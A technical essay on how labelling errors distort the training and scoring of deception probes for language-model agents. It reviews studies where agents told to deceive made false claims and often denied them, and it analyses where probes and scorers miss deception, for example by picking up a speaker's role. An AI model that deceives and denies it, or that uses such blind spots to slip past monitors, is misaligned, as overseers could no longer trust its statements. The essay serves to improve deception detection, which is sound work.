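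The agents told to deceive admitted a falsehood in 82% of the runs where the scorer had found one. The agents told to persuade admitted one in only about a third of such runs, although their prompt had forbidden them to make anything up. More of their false claims may have been honest mistakes, or a model may be less willing to confess to lying when its instructions forbade it. The self-reports don't show which explanation is right.

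Smith, Guo and colleagues suggest treating the admitted false claims as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the unadmitted ones as an upper bound on hallucination. Both bounds assume that an agent never describes an honest mistake as deliberate. That may be wrong, because the agent is questioned at the end of a conversation whose prompt told it to deceive, and it could infer that its errors must have been deliberate.

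Models also differ in what they count as deception, and the villagers in *WOLF* apparently counted ordinary caution. In *Do Language Models Deceive?* (2026), models bidding in art auctions classified their own tactics, using labels such as false disinterest and strategic misdirection. The study reports deception in 44% of competitive interactions, although the models were not told to deceive. A bidder who hides its enthusiasm may be trying to create a false belief, but other bidders expect this. If the 44% depends on the models' own classifications, it partly reflects how readily they apply these labels to ordinary bidding.

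### Selection by admission

Some studies accept a deception label only if the speaker admits the deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* does this in one of its two main analyses, which keeps a deception run only if the scorer found a false claim and the agent acknowledged making one. This rule removes many honest mistakes, but it also excludes lies that the agent never admitted, which biases the sample toward agents that admit lying.

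The models differed greatly in how often they admitted their falsehoods. When told to deceive, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted a falsehood in essentially all of the runs where it had made a false claim, GPT-5.4 in 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 18%. Gemini made false claims in 99% of its 1,800 runs and Claude in 39%, or about 1,780 runs against 700. Requiring an admission as well leaves about 1,780 Gemini examples and 130 Claude examples, which raises the ratio between them from about 2.5 to 14.

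Some of the false claims behind Claude's low admission rate may have been ordinary errors, since it refused to deceive in 69% of its runs. But the requirement has the same effect on the dataset whether they were errors or lies. It also skews the dataset towards some topics, because agents admitted 90% of their falsehoods when discussing data protection and 68% when discussing code.

The bias may have little effect on estimates of how well deception works, because the overseer approved the request in 44% of runs with an admitted false claim and 40% of runs with an unadmitted one. It is a bigger problem for detecting deception, because the missing examples come from agents that deceive and then deny it. Labelling those examples honest would be worse, since any deliberate deception among them would be missed.

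### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate a labeller's errors is to have people check a random sample of its labels. The sample has to include unflagged statements, which the audit by Coffey and colleagues did not cover.

Suppose a detector labels 10,000 statements and flags 600. Auditors review a random sample of 100 flagged statements and another of 200 unflagged ones, using all the available evidence.

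| Detector's label | Statements | Audited | Judged deceptive | Estimated deceptive in whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | 600 | 100 | 60 | 360 |
| Honest | 9,400 | 200 | 4 | 188 |

An estimated 548 statements were deceptive. The detector missed 188 of them, a miss rate of 34%. It also wrongly flagged 240 of the 9,452 honest statements, a false-flag rate of 2.5%.

The miss rate is very uncertain because it depends on four statements. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5.0%. The unflagged group could therefore contain from 73 to 473 deceptive statements, which puts the miss rate between 17% and 57% even if the figure of 360 is exactly right. The false-flag rate is much less uncertain, at roughly 2% to 3%.

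If the auditors read 1,000 unflagged statements and again found 2% deceptive, the interval for the miss rate would narrow to between 25% and 45%, a modest gain for that much reading. A second labeller can help by showing the auditors where to look. If a game master suspects 300 of the statements that a rule left unflagged, auditors can sample those heavily and the rest lightly, then weight each group's results by the size of the group.

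An audit can also show that errors follow a pattern. When Smith, Guo and colleagues audited 104 transcripts, 23% of the scorer's flags were wrong. Many errors had common causes, such as an agent repeating what a tool had told it or stating the role in its brief. They removed five such types of error from the whole dataset, but this affected only 5,843 of 91,114 findings (6.4%). If the audited transcripts were typical, most of the wrong flags remain.

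### Estimating errors from the labels alone

Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one to check them against. Statisticians developed methods to estimate the tests' error rates from their pattern of agreement, and the same methods can be applied to deception labels.

Hui and Walter's method (1980) needs two tests and two populations in which the condition is not equally common. An experimenter could use a rule and a game master as the tests, and negotiations with and without an incentive to lie as the populations. Let π be the share of statements in a population that are deceptive, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the labellers' miss rates, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be their false-flag rates. Then the share of statements that both flag is:

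π(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) + (1 − π)*f*₁*f*₂

The first part covers deceptive statements that both labellers catch, and the second covers honest statements that both wrongly flag. Similar equations give the shares that only one labeller flags. The share that neither flags adds no further information, because the four shares must sum to 1.

One population therefore gives only three equations for five unknowns. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own value of π, making six equations for six unknowns. The equations still have two solutions, with the meanings of "deceptive" and "honest" swapped, so the experimenter also has to assume that the labellers do better than chance.

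The method also assumes that each labeller has the same error rates in both populations, but the action rule's error rates differed widely between the two games from *When Agents Lie*.

Dawid and Skene's model (1979), originally for clinicians who recorded different answers about the same patients, can work with a single population if there are at least three labellers. A rule, a game master and the speaker's own account would be just enough. The usual procedure goes like this:

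1. Guess the true label of each statement, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's miss rate and false-flag rate as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each statement is deceptive, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

To see how the weighting works, suppose that 10% of statements are deceptive and that the model has arrived at these error rates:

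| Labeller | Miss rate | False-flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 30% | 1% |
| Game master | 20% | 10% |
| Speaker's own account | 50% | 2% |

The rule flags a statement as deceptive, but the game master and the speaker call it honest. Before any labelling, the odds that the statement is deceptive are 1 to 9. The rule's flag multiplies these odds by 0.70/0.01, the game master's "honest" by 0.20/0.90, and the speaker's denial by 0.50/0.98. The resulting odds are about 0.88 to 1, a 47% probability of deception. A majority vote would have labelled the statement honest, but the model gives nearly even odds because the rule flags only 1% of honest statements.

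### When labellers share a blind spot

Both methods assume that labellers make their mistakes independently, meaning that among statements with the same true label, one labeller's error does not make another's more likely. This assumption often fails for rules and game masters, because both use the same records and tend to get the same kinds of statement wrong.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 statements are deceptive. Half of these are plain lies about recorded facts, and the other half concern things nobody recorded. Two labellers, working independently, each catch 90% of the plain lies and none of the other deceptive statements. Neither flags an honest statement. Each labeller then flags 45 statements, and on average 40.5 statements are flagged by both.

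With no false flags, the independence assumption gives a simple estimate of the number of deceptive statements:

45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50

The estimated miss rate is therefore 10%, but each labeller actually misses 55 of the 100. Adding more labellers with the same blind spot would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

Shared false flags cause the opposite error. If the rule and the game master both flag every misread number, the model counts their agreement as strong evidence of deception. It would also count Thursday's sale of the car twice, because both labellers relied on it.

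*Inter-Agent Influence* contains a real example of a shared blind spot. Among the code reviews in which an agent had been told to deceive, 393 ended in approval and the scorer found no false claim. The researchers read a random sample of 30. In 24 of them, the overseer had downgraded the problem at least partly because the agent had asserted something about the system that no document covered. For instance, an agent might claim that the system accepted traffic only from certain addresses, and the overseer would repeat this as fact. The scorer flags only claims that the documents contradict, so it did not flag these assertions. The agent admitted inventing such an assertion in only one case.

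The scorer and the self-report therefore both missed nearly all of these assertions. No analysis of their agreement could have revealed this, and people found it only by reading unflagged transcripts. Statisticians have extended both methods to allow for dependent errors, but the extensions add unknowns, and estimating these requires more labellers, more populations or an audit. It also helps to use labellers that rely on different evidence. For example, checking what the agent believed before the conversation can work where a comparison with records fails.

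### Cases an audit cannot settle

Auditors make mistakes too, although an audit treats their judgements as the truth. Smith, Guo and colleagues paid 247 people to check the scorers' work. Two people judging the same false-claim finding agreed 77% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.01. They would have agreed about that often by chance, because most people accepted most findings. They showed almost no agreement about which findings were wrong. Experts may do better, although the Diplomacy experts rarely identified the same lies as the players.

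Better auditors still could not resolve every case. Rereading the car seller's promise would not tell them whether the seller meant to keep the car until Friday. If they had to choose a label, they might all call the promise deceptive, but their agreement would show only that they interpret broken promises the same way. In the code reviews, the auditors could likewise see that no document supported an agent's assertion, but not whether the agent believed it.

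Auditors should therefore be able to mark a statement as undetermined, so that the researcher can report a range. Suppose that in the audit of 200 unflagged statements, the auditors judged four deceptive and could not decide about another eight. If all eight were honest, the detector's miss rate would be 34%, as before. If all eight were deceptive, the detector would have missed an estimated 564 of 924 deceptive statements, or 61%. Reading more transcripts would reduce the sampling error around both figures but would not close the gap between them.

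## How label errors change a probe's accuracy

Researchers normally train a probe on some of the statements a labeller has labelled and score it on the rest. Errors in the test labels change only the probe's score, but errors in the training labels can change what the probe learns, so it may do worse even on perfect test labels.

An experimenter can separate the two effects by corrupting only the training labels or only the test labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 datasets but tested every probe on the original labels. With game transcripts, the same labeller usually supplies both the training and test labels, so the final score combines the two effects.

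### Scoring a finished probe

Let *a* be the share of statements labelled deceptive that are truly honest, and *b* the share of statements labelled honest that are truly deceptive. These differ from the false-flag and miss rates, which are shares of the truly honest and truly deceptive statements respectively. Let *A* be the probe's true AUROC.

A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen statement labelled deceptive a higher score than a randomly chosen statement labelled honest. Each label may be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

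| Statement labelled deceptive is really | Statement labelled honest is really | How often | Chance that the first scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | Honest | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Honest | Honest | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| Honest | Deceptive | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

The last column assumes random label error. If the labeller's mistakes depend on nothing except the true class, the honest statements it wrongly flags have the same spread of probe scores as the honest statements it leaves alone. Comparing one with the other is then a coin toss. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives:

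measured AUROC = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*A* + 0.5(1 − *a*)*b* + 0.5*a*(1 − *b*) + *ab*(1 − *A*)

which simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) reached the same result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* by averaging a classifier's error over all its possible thresholds. Random label error multiplies the probe's advantage over chance by 1 − *a* − *b*, which pulls its score towards 0.5, so even a perfect probe scores only 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2.

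If *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, a good probe scores below 0.5. This can happen with real labels. In the Volunteer's Dilemma games from *When Agents Lie*, the action rule and the private plans rarely marked the same turns as deceptive. If the private plans are the correct standard, *a* is about 0.96 and *b* is about 0.26. A perfect deception probe would then score 0.39 against the rule's labels. In the Diner's Dilemma, the same probe would score almost exactly 1 against the rule's labels.

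### A rule and a game master on 1,000 statements

Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are deceptive, and a probe has a true AUROC of 0.95. A rule and a game master each label all the statements, and both make only random errors. The error rates below are hypothetical.

| | Rule | Game master |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate | 40% | 10% |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 15% |
| Deceptive statements flagged | 60 | 90 |
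| Honest statements flagged | 18 | 135 |
| *a* | 18/78 = 0.23 | 135/225 = 0.60 |
| *b* | 40/922 = 0.04 | 10/775 = 0.01 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The game master finds 50% more deceptive statements than the rule does, but the probe scores much lower against the game master's labels because honest statements outnumber deceptive ones nine to one. In a set of 1,000 statements, each percentage point on the false-flag rate adds nine honest statements to the flagged group, which contains at most 100 deceptive ones. Each point on the miss rate moves only one deceptive statement into the unflagged group, where it has little effect among several hundred honest ones.

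If half the statements were deceptive, the ranking of the two labellers would reverse, with a measured AUROC of about 0.81 using the rule's labels and 0.84 using the game master's. If only 1% were deceptive, this excellent probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.53 using the game master's labels.

Experimenters often balance a test set so that it has equal numbers of each label, but this doesn't lower the error rate within each label. If 60% of the flagged statements are honest, a random sample of them will still be about 60% honest, however many unflagged statements the test set includes.

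Checking the flagged statements by hand works much better. If people read the 225 statements the game master flagged and correctly relabel the 135 honest ones, *a* falls to zero and *b* is 10/910. The measured AUROC rises from 0.67 to about 0.945 without anyone reading the other 775 statements. Checking the rule's 78 flags in the same way raises the AUROC measured with its labels from 0.83 to 0.93. A labeller with many false flags and few misses is therefore a good first filter if somebody has time to read what it flags.

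*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version of the formula. If each label flips with probability *p*, the measured AUROC is *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. This is correct when the two classes are equally common, because *a* and *b* then both equal *p*, but it gives much too high a figure when deception is rare. With *p* at 10% and 100 deceptive statements in 1,000, the formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.86 for a probe whose true AUROC is 0.95. The actual figure is 0.72, because half of the statements labelled deceptive would be honest.

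Random label error shrinks every probe's advantage over chance by the same factor, so with enough test statements the better probe still scores higher. But the gaps between probes shrink too. Two probes with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would differ by only 0.02 against the game master's labels, and on a small test set the worse probe could easily score higher.

### Labels that make a probe look better

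Systematic label error can instead raise the score. Suppose players make 1,000 statements in a game with hidden impostors. Impostors make 300 of them, including all 120 deceptive ones. The other 880 are honest. An experimenter uses role labels, which mark all 300 impostor statements as deceptive.

A probe that detects only whether the speaker is an impostor would give every impostor statement a high score and every other statement a low one. These scores would match the role labels perfectly, so the probe's measured AUROC would be 1.0.

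The probe does worse when measured against the truth. A deceptive statement always comes from an impostor, so it scores higher than the 700 honest statements from other players and ties with the 180 honest ones from impostors. Counting a tie as half, the true AUROC is (700 + 90)/880, or about 0.90. If the probe flags every impostor statement, 120 of its 300 flags are correct, a precision of 40%.

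A probe that detected deception perfectly would score lower on the experimenter's test.

| Probe | AUROC against role labels | AUROC against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects only the role | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Detects deception perfectly | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An experimenter choosing between these two on role labels would pick the wrong one, and no increase in the number of statements would help.

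The earlier derivation fails here at its third row, where both statements are really honest. If the label errors were random, the probe would be equally likely to score either statement higher. Here, one statement always comes from an impostor and the other from a non-impostor, and the role probe always scores the impostor's statement higher. For this probe, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at zero, the random-error formula would give 0.66 instead of 1.0.

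Anyone who has audited the labels can use this mismatch. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is zero, no probe can score above 0.70 under random error, except by chance. A probe that scores well above 0.70 must be partly predicting the labeller's mistakes.

Even the true AUROC of 0.90 overstates how well the role probe detects deception, because most of the pairs of statements it is computed from compare an impostor with another player. Among impostors' statements alone, the probe's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. This check requires correct labels for individual statements, because role labels give all the impostors' statements the same label.

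### A measured case of shared bias

The best evidence that shared bias distorts scores in practice comes from research on uncertainty in language models. The methods being tested score how likely each answer is to be wrong. Thousands of answers are too many to check by hand, so an automatic function compares each one with a reference answer and labels it right or wrong. This is the same setup as testing a probe on automatic deception labels.

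*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods using seven labelling functions. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers look more uncertain. A common labelling function, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, tends to give longer answers lower scores. When a long answer is correct, the function may label it as wrong while the method rates it as uncertain, and the method then gets credit for detecting an error that isn't there.

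Label errors changed the ranking of methods. Using answer length alone did about as well as more sophisticated methods under the word-overlap labels, but it came last under labels from language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues tried to exploit the problem by picking the labelling function that most favoured each method. A method based only on answer length then ranked in the top three in 56% of cases, up from 31% when several language-model judges were averaged. A method based on the least probable word in the answer rose from 12.5% to 50%.

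Neither study concerns deception, but the mechanism requires only that the detector and the labeller respond to the same feature. In game transcripts, the speaker's role is an obvious candidate. Message length may be another, since a longer message contains more claims that a rule could flag. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model in the method and in the judge, because their errors are then likely to be correlated. There is a similar risk when the game master and the agent under study share an underlying model, since the probe takes that model's activations as input.

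Exact rules reduce this problem without removing it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) grades answers by exact match, which ignores length. But its multiple-choice grader marks any answer it cannot parse as wrong, so length still affects the labels if long answers are unparseable more often. Similarly, a rule-based detector that labels every unparseable statement honest would tend to label vague statements honest, and a probe could then score well partly by detecting vagueness.

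### What a probe learns from random errors

Suppose that statements with a certain pattern of activations have a true probability *p* of being deceptive. If the labeller has miss rate *m* and false-flag rate *f*, and its errors are random, the probability that it labels such a statement deceptive is:

(1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*

As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, the probability that a statement is labelled deceptive rises with *p*, the probability that it is deceptive. The best possible ranking of statements is therefore the same for noisy labels as for correct ones.

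| True probability of deception | Chance of a "deceptive" label from the rule | Chance of a "deceptive" label from the game master |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 54.2% | 82.5% |

The probe ranks statements in the right order, but its probabilities are wrong. If a probe learned the rule's labels exactly and flagged anything above 50%, it would flag only statements with a true probability of deception above 83%. With the game master's labels, the cut-off would be 47%. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same theory to astronomy, identifies the threshold as the only problem that random label errors leave.

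That conclusion assumes unlimited data and, as Menon and colleagues specify, a "suitably rich" set of functions to choose from. A linear probe can only rank examples by a weighted sum of the activations, which may not give the best ranking. In that case, label errors can change which linear probe fits best.

For one simple linear probe, random error is provably harmless given enough data. The difference-of-means probe, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe among other designs, averages the activations for each class and subtracts one average from the other. Let μ₁ be the true average for deceptive statements and μ₀ the true average for honest ones. With noisy labels, the probe's direction is:

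[(1 − *a*)μ₁ + *a*μ₀] − [(1 − *b*)μ₀ + *b*μ₁] = (1 − *a* − *b*)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The probe's direction is the same as with correct labels. Its length changes by the same factor that shrinks the AUROC, but length doesn't affect how the probe ranks statements.

With limited data, the shorter vector is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. If activations are about equally spread out in both classes, the experimenter needs roughly 2.4 times as many statements with the rule's labels, and 3.4 times as many with the game master's, to find the direction as precisely as with correct labels.

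Logistic regression, the more common choice for probes, has no such guarantee when the best ranking isn't linear. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, report from earlier work that training directly on noisy labels holds promise for only a couple of loss functions, and the logistic loss is not one of them. Logistic regression may still do well in practice, but the experimenter has to check this on clean labels.

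Noisy labels also make it harder to choose between probes. Kantamneni and colleagues normally picked the method that scored best on held-out validation data, but they didn't do this in the label-noise experiments because the validation labels were corrupted too. Instead, they compared two fixed methods: logistic regression on the raw activations, and a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. The sparse autoencoder probe did no better at any noise level. When labels are flipped at random, corrupted validation labels are mostly a problem at high noise. With balanced classes and 40% of labels flipped, two probes whose true AUROCs differ by 0.05 would differ by only 0.01 on the validation data, and with 50% flipped the labels would not help to choose between them.

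The assumption of plentiful data is weakest for deceptive examples, since there may be only a handful. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with between one and ten positive examples and found that adding many negative ones helped. For the five best probes, using 340 honest examples from MASK, rather than only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.055. With three positives, a single false flag means that a third of the deceptive class is honest, and there are too few other positives to average out the error. Unflagged statements are much safer as negatives. In the constructed case, 96% of the statements the rule leaves unflagged are honest, as are 99% of those the game master leaves unflagged. It would therefore be sensible to check the positives by hand and leave the negatives unchecked, although Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test their probes with wrong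 labels.

### Why systematic errors do not average out

When errors are systematic, *m* and *f* vary from one kind of statement to another, and the order in the table above may not hold. Suppose a game master misses 10% of deception on every subject, but wrongly flags 5% of honest remarks about brakes and 60% of those about mileage, because sellers keep misreading the mileage record. A remark about brakes with a 50% chance of being deceptive is then labelled "deceptive" 47.5% of the time, while a remark about mileage with a 10% chance is labelled "deceptive" 63% of the time.

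A probe trained on these labels should rank the mileage remark higher. If it does not, more training data will make it do so, because the labels contain that pattern. Random errors cancel out because they are unrelated to anything in the activations, but these errors are related to the subject of the remark, which a language model's activations almost certainly represent.

Systematic label errors don't change the best ranking of statements as long as a higher true probability of deception always means a higher chance of a "deceptive" label. This can hold even when a labeller makes most of its mistakes on borderline statements.

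Role labels make a difference-of-means probe respond to a speaker's role as well as to deception. Let *r* be the difference in average activations between honest impostors and other honest players, and let *d* be the difference between deceptive and honest statements by impostors. In the impostor game, 40% of the impostors' statements are deceptive, so role labels give the direction *r* + 0.4*d*, in which role has two and a half times the weight of deception.

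Correct labels would not remove the role's effect on the probe either. They give *d* + 0.8*r*, because every deceptive statement comes from an impostor while only about a fifth of the honest ones do. The role is evidence of deception in this game, so a probe that uses it will do better on average. It will also give an honest impostor's statements higher deception scores, and it may fail in a game where ordinary players lie too. To isolate *d*, the experimenter has to train on impostors' statements alone, each labelled correctly.

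### Correcting the test score

If the errors are random, the AUROC formula can be run backwards:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

This requires *a* and *b*, which can be estimated directly by auditing flagged and unflagged statements. With the game master's labels, the measured 0.67 becomes 0.95 again.

Small errors in the audit have a large effect on the corrected AUROC. If auditors read 100 of the game master's flags and found 60 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *a* would run from about 0.5 to 0.7. The corrected AUROC is 0.86 at 0.5 and 1.11 at 0.7, which is above the maximum of 1. The same correction turns the role probe's perfect score into 1.75, so the errors behind that score cannot have been random.

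More elaborate methods have a similar limit. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates, even from corrupted labels, the best AUROC any detector could achieve, but it does not cover errors that depend on the example in arbitrary ways. Recovering the true probabilities in that case would require further assumptions about the errors.

### Correcting the training loss

Training a probe means choosing the weights that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the probe's output moves away from the label. Let *L*ᴅ be the loss on a statement if its label is "deceptive", and *L*ʜ the loss if its label is "honest". Natarajan and colleagues replace these with:

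- for a statement labelled deceptive, [(1 − *f*)*L*ᴅ − *mL*ʜ]/(1 − *m* − *f*)
- for a statement labelled honest, [(1 − *m*)*L*ʜ − *fL*ᴅ]/(1 − *m* − *f*)

With the game master's error rates, a "deceptive" label gives a loss of 1.133*L*ᴅ − 0.133*L*ʜ, and an "honest" label gives 1.2*L*ʜ − 0.2*L*ᴅ. Out of 20 identical honest statements, the game master labels an average of 17 honest and three deceptive. The 17 contribute 20.4*L*ʜ − 3.4*L*ᴅ and the three contribute 3.4*L*ᴅ − 0.4*L*ʜ. The total is 20*L*ʜ, the same loss that correct labels would give.

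The correction needs both the miss rate and the false-flag rate. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) gives a similar correction in terms of *a* and *b*, which may suit an experimenter who has audited samples of both labels.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which multiplies the loss on each statement by a weight that depends only on its label. The weight is (1 + *m* − *f*)/2 for statements labelled deceptive and (1 − *m* + *f*)/2 for those labelled honest. For the rule, these weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so a flagged statement counts more than twice as much as an unflagged one. This is reasonable because the rule rarely flags honest statements but misses a lot of deception. For the game master, the weights are nearly equal (0.475 and 0.525).

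In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tuned the label error rates by cross-validation instead of measuring them. On one artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. They corrupted the labels at random, so this result is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on labels with systematic errors.

### Correcting the share of deceptive statements

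Experimenters often want to know how common deception is, as well as which statements are deceptive. The obvious estimate is the share that the labeller flags, which is 7.8% for the rule and 22.5% for the game master in the constructed case. The true figure is 10%. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. If *q* is the share flagged, it is:

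true share = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

For the rule this is (0.078 − 0.02)/0.58, and for the game master (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75. Both equal 10%.

Like the loss correction, this correction requires the miss rate and the false-flag rate. The false-flag rate matters most when deception is rare. If the experimenter assumed that the game master's false-flag rate was 12% instead of 15%, the estimate would be 13.5%, and if they assumed it was 18%, the estimate would be about 6%.

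Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example with the same difficulty. Twelve of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

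The error rates must also apply to the data being corrected. In the impostor game, role labels have a miss rate of zero and a false-flag rate of 180/880, or 20.5%, and the correction turns the 30% of statements flagged as deceptive into the true 12%. If the experimenter uses the same rates for a new game in which impostors make half of the statements and again deceive in 40% of them, the correction gives 37%, while the true share of deceptive statements is 20%.

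Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when errors differ between groups. If a game master is harsher on impostors, impostors and other players should be audited separately and the correction applied to each group. This does not work for role labels, which mark every statement by an impostor as deceptive. Among those statements, the labels have a miss rate of zero and a false-flag rate of 100%, so the correction divides by zero.

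## What deception-probe experiments show about their labels

Published probe scores seldom come with error rates for the labels, so readers can rarely apply the corrections above. They can still learn a good deal from the source of the labels. If one labeller supplied both the training and test labels, a probe can score well by learning that labeller's mistakes. This is less likely if the two sets came from different sources, but both may still depend on something other than deception, such as the speaker's role.

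### The Among Us probe

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini label 400 games played by Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, for about $2 in total. For each turn, GPT-4o-mini received the player's role, memory, private thinking and action, and scored lying and deception separately from 1 to 10. This is game-master annotation as defined here because GPT-4o-mini had the player's private information, although separate code ran the game.

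The judge's prompt defines lying as "purely about factual correctness, not strategy", so an impostor that truthfully describes what it was doing is not lying. Deception covers any attempt to mislead the other players, by words or by actions. Since 77% of turns involved no speech, many deception labels must concern actions. For example, an impostor could be labelled deceptive for faking a task without speaking.

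Few scores fell between 3 and 7, so moving the cut-off between "deceptive" and "honest" within that range would change few labels. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say that the scores were not well calibrated, but they inspected some by hand and concluded that the binary labels derived from them were correct. The gap in the scores does not show that the labels are accurate, because a judge that gave every impostor a 9 and every crewmate a 1 would produce the same gap. The paper reports no miss rate or false-flag rate.

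The probe that scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception was trained on RepEng, a published set of contrasting examples in which a model is prompted to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Its training labels therefore came from the instruction in the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini supplied only the test labels.

The RepEng probe was trained on data from outside this game, so it could not have learned some artefacts that a probe trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels could have. These include GPT-4o-mini's labelling habits, such as flagging any turn with a long private plan, and associations between certain words and deception in this particular game.

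A probe could still use role as a cue in the test. An impostor's prompt states its role and lists its fellow impostors, and the judge's prompt also states the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the deception labels correlate closely with role. A probe that learned to recognise a model instructed to be dishonest might also recognise one instructed to play an impostor. As in the earlier role-label example, such a probe could score almost perfectly without distinguishing an impostor's lies from its true statements.

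By a rough calculation, a detector that used only each player's role might score at least as high as the published results. Suppose the two impostors among the seven players take two-sevenths of the turns and the judge never flags a crewmate. The role detector would then score 0.99 for deception if the judge flagged 95% of the impostors' turns, and 0.94 for lying if the judge flagged two-thirds of them. These shares are guesses, but they fit the paper's observations that crewmates almost never lie and that impostors sometimes tell the truth.

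Some of the paper's other results narrow down what the probe detects, but it could still be detecting role. Probes trained on instructed dishonesty failed on TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with correct and incorrect answers and has no system prompt. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model reading a wrong answer isn't trying to deceive anyone, and when they let Phi-4 continue from wrong answers, it often moved back towards the truth. So the probe probably doesn't just detect false text. But TruthfulQA has no roles either, so a probe that detected role would also fail on it.

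Probes trained on smaller and smaller subsets of the data pointed in increasingly different directions but performed equally well, so a high AUROC doesn't show which property a probe has found. In another test, individual features from a sparse autoencoder were scored directly against the impostor and crewmate roles. The best, a feature for promoting honesty, reached an AUROC of 0.967. Because the labels were the roles, this figure measures how well the feature distinguishes impostors from crewmates.

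Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work by detecting words associated with the two roles. To guard against this, they kept the prompts simple and examined the probe's score on each token. They found that the probe sometimes gave high scores to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". The check described earlier, computing the AUROC on impostors' turns alone, would be more direct, because role could not explain the result if the AUROC for lying stayed near 0.94.

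### Apollo's choice of honest examples

An earlier study, Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), took its training data from the same source as RepEng. The AI safety organisation fitted logistic regressions to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them in more realistic scenarios where the model responded deceptively. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso cite the study as using a language model's feedback to create its labels. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

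Apollo also ran the probe on ordinary answers to requests unrelated to deception, as a control. The probe fired far less on these, and Apollo concluded that it may partly detect text about deception, whether or not the text is deceptive. The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. These results make the role explanation for the Among Us scores more plausible, since an impostor's prompt and private thinking are full of text about deceiving people.

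A probe's score also depends on which honest examples it is tested against. Apollo trained one probe on role-play scenarios in which a character had an incentive to lie. It distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones well, but not from the control responses. Another probe read the model's activations after the researchers had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It distinguished deceptive responses from the controls almost perfectly. Testing either probe against only one kind of honest example could therefore give misleading results.

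Apollo gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although Apollo had spent more effort on improving the probes. So most of these labels could be predicted from the text alone, and a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that it can detect anything the transcript doesn't reveal. Apollo says it would like to see probes tested where the deception is not obvious from the transcript.

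### Correct labels that fit two explanations

A probe can measure the wrong thing even if every training label is correct. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the other one.

Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret bit from conversations with allies. In those conversations, the model is supposed to answer with the true bit, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical training labels. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth.

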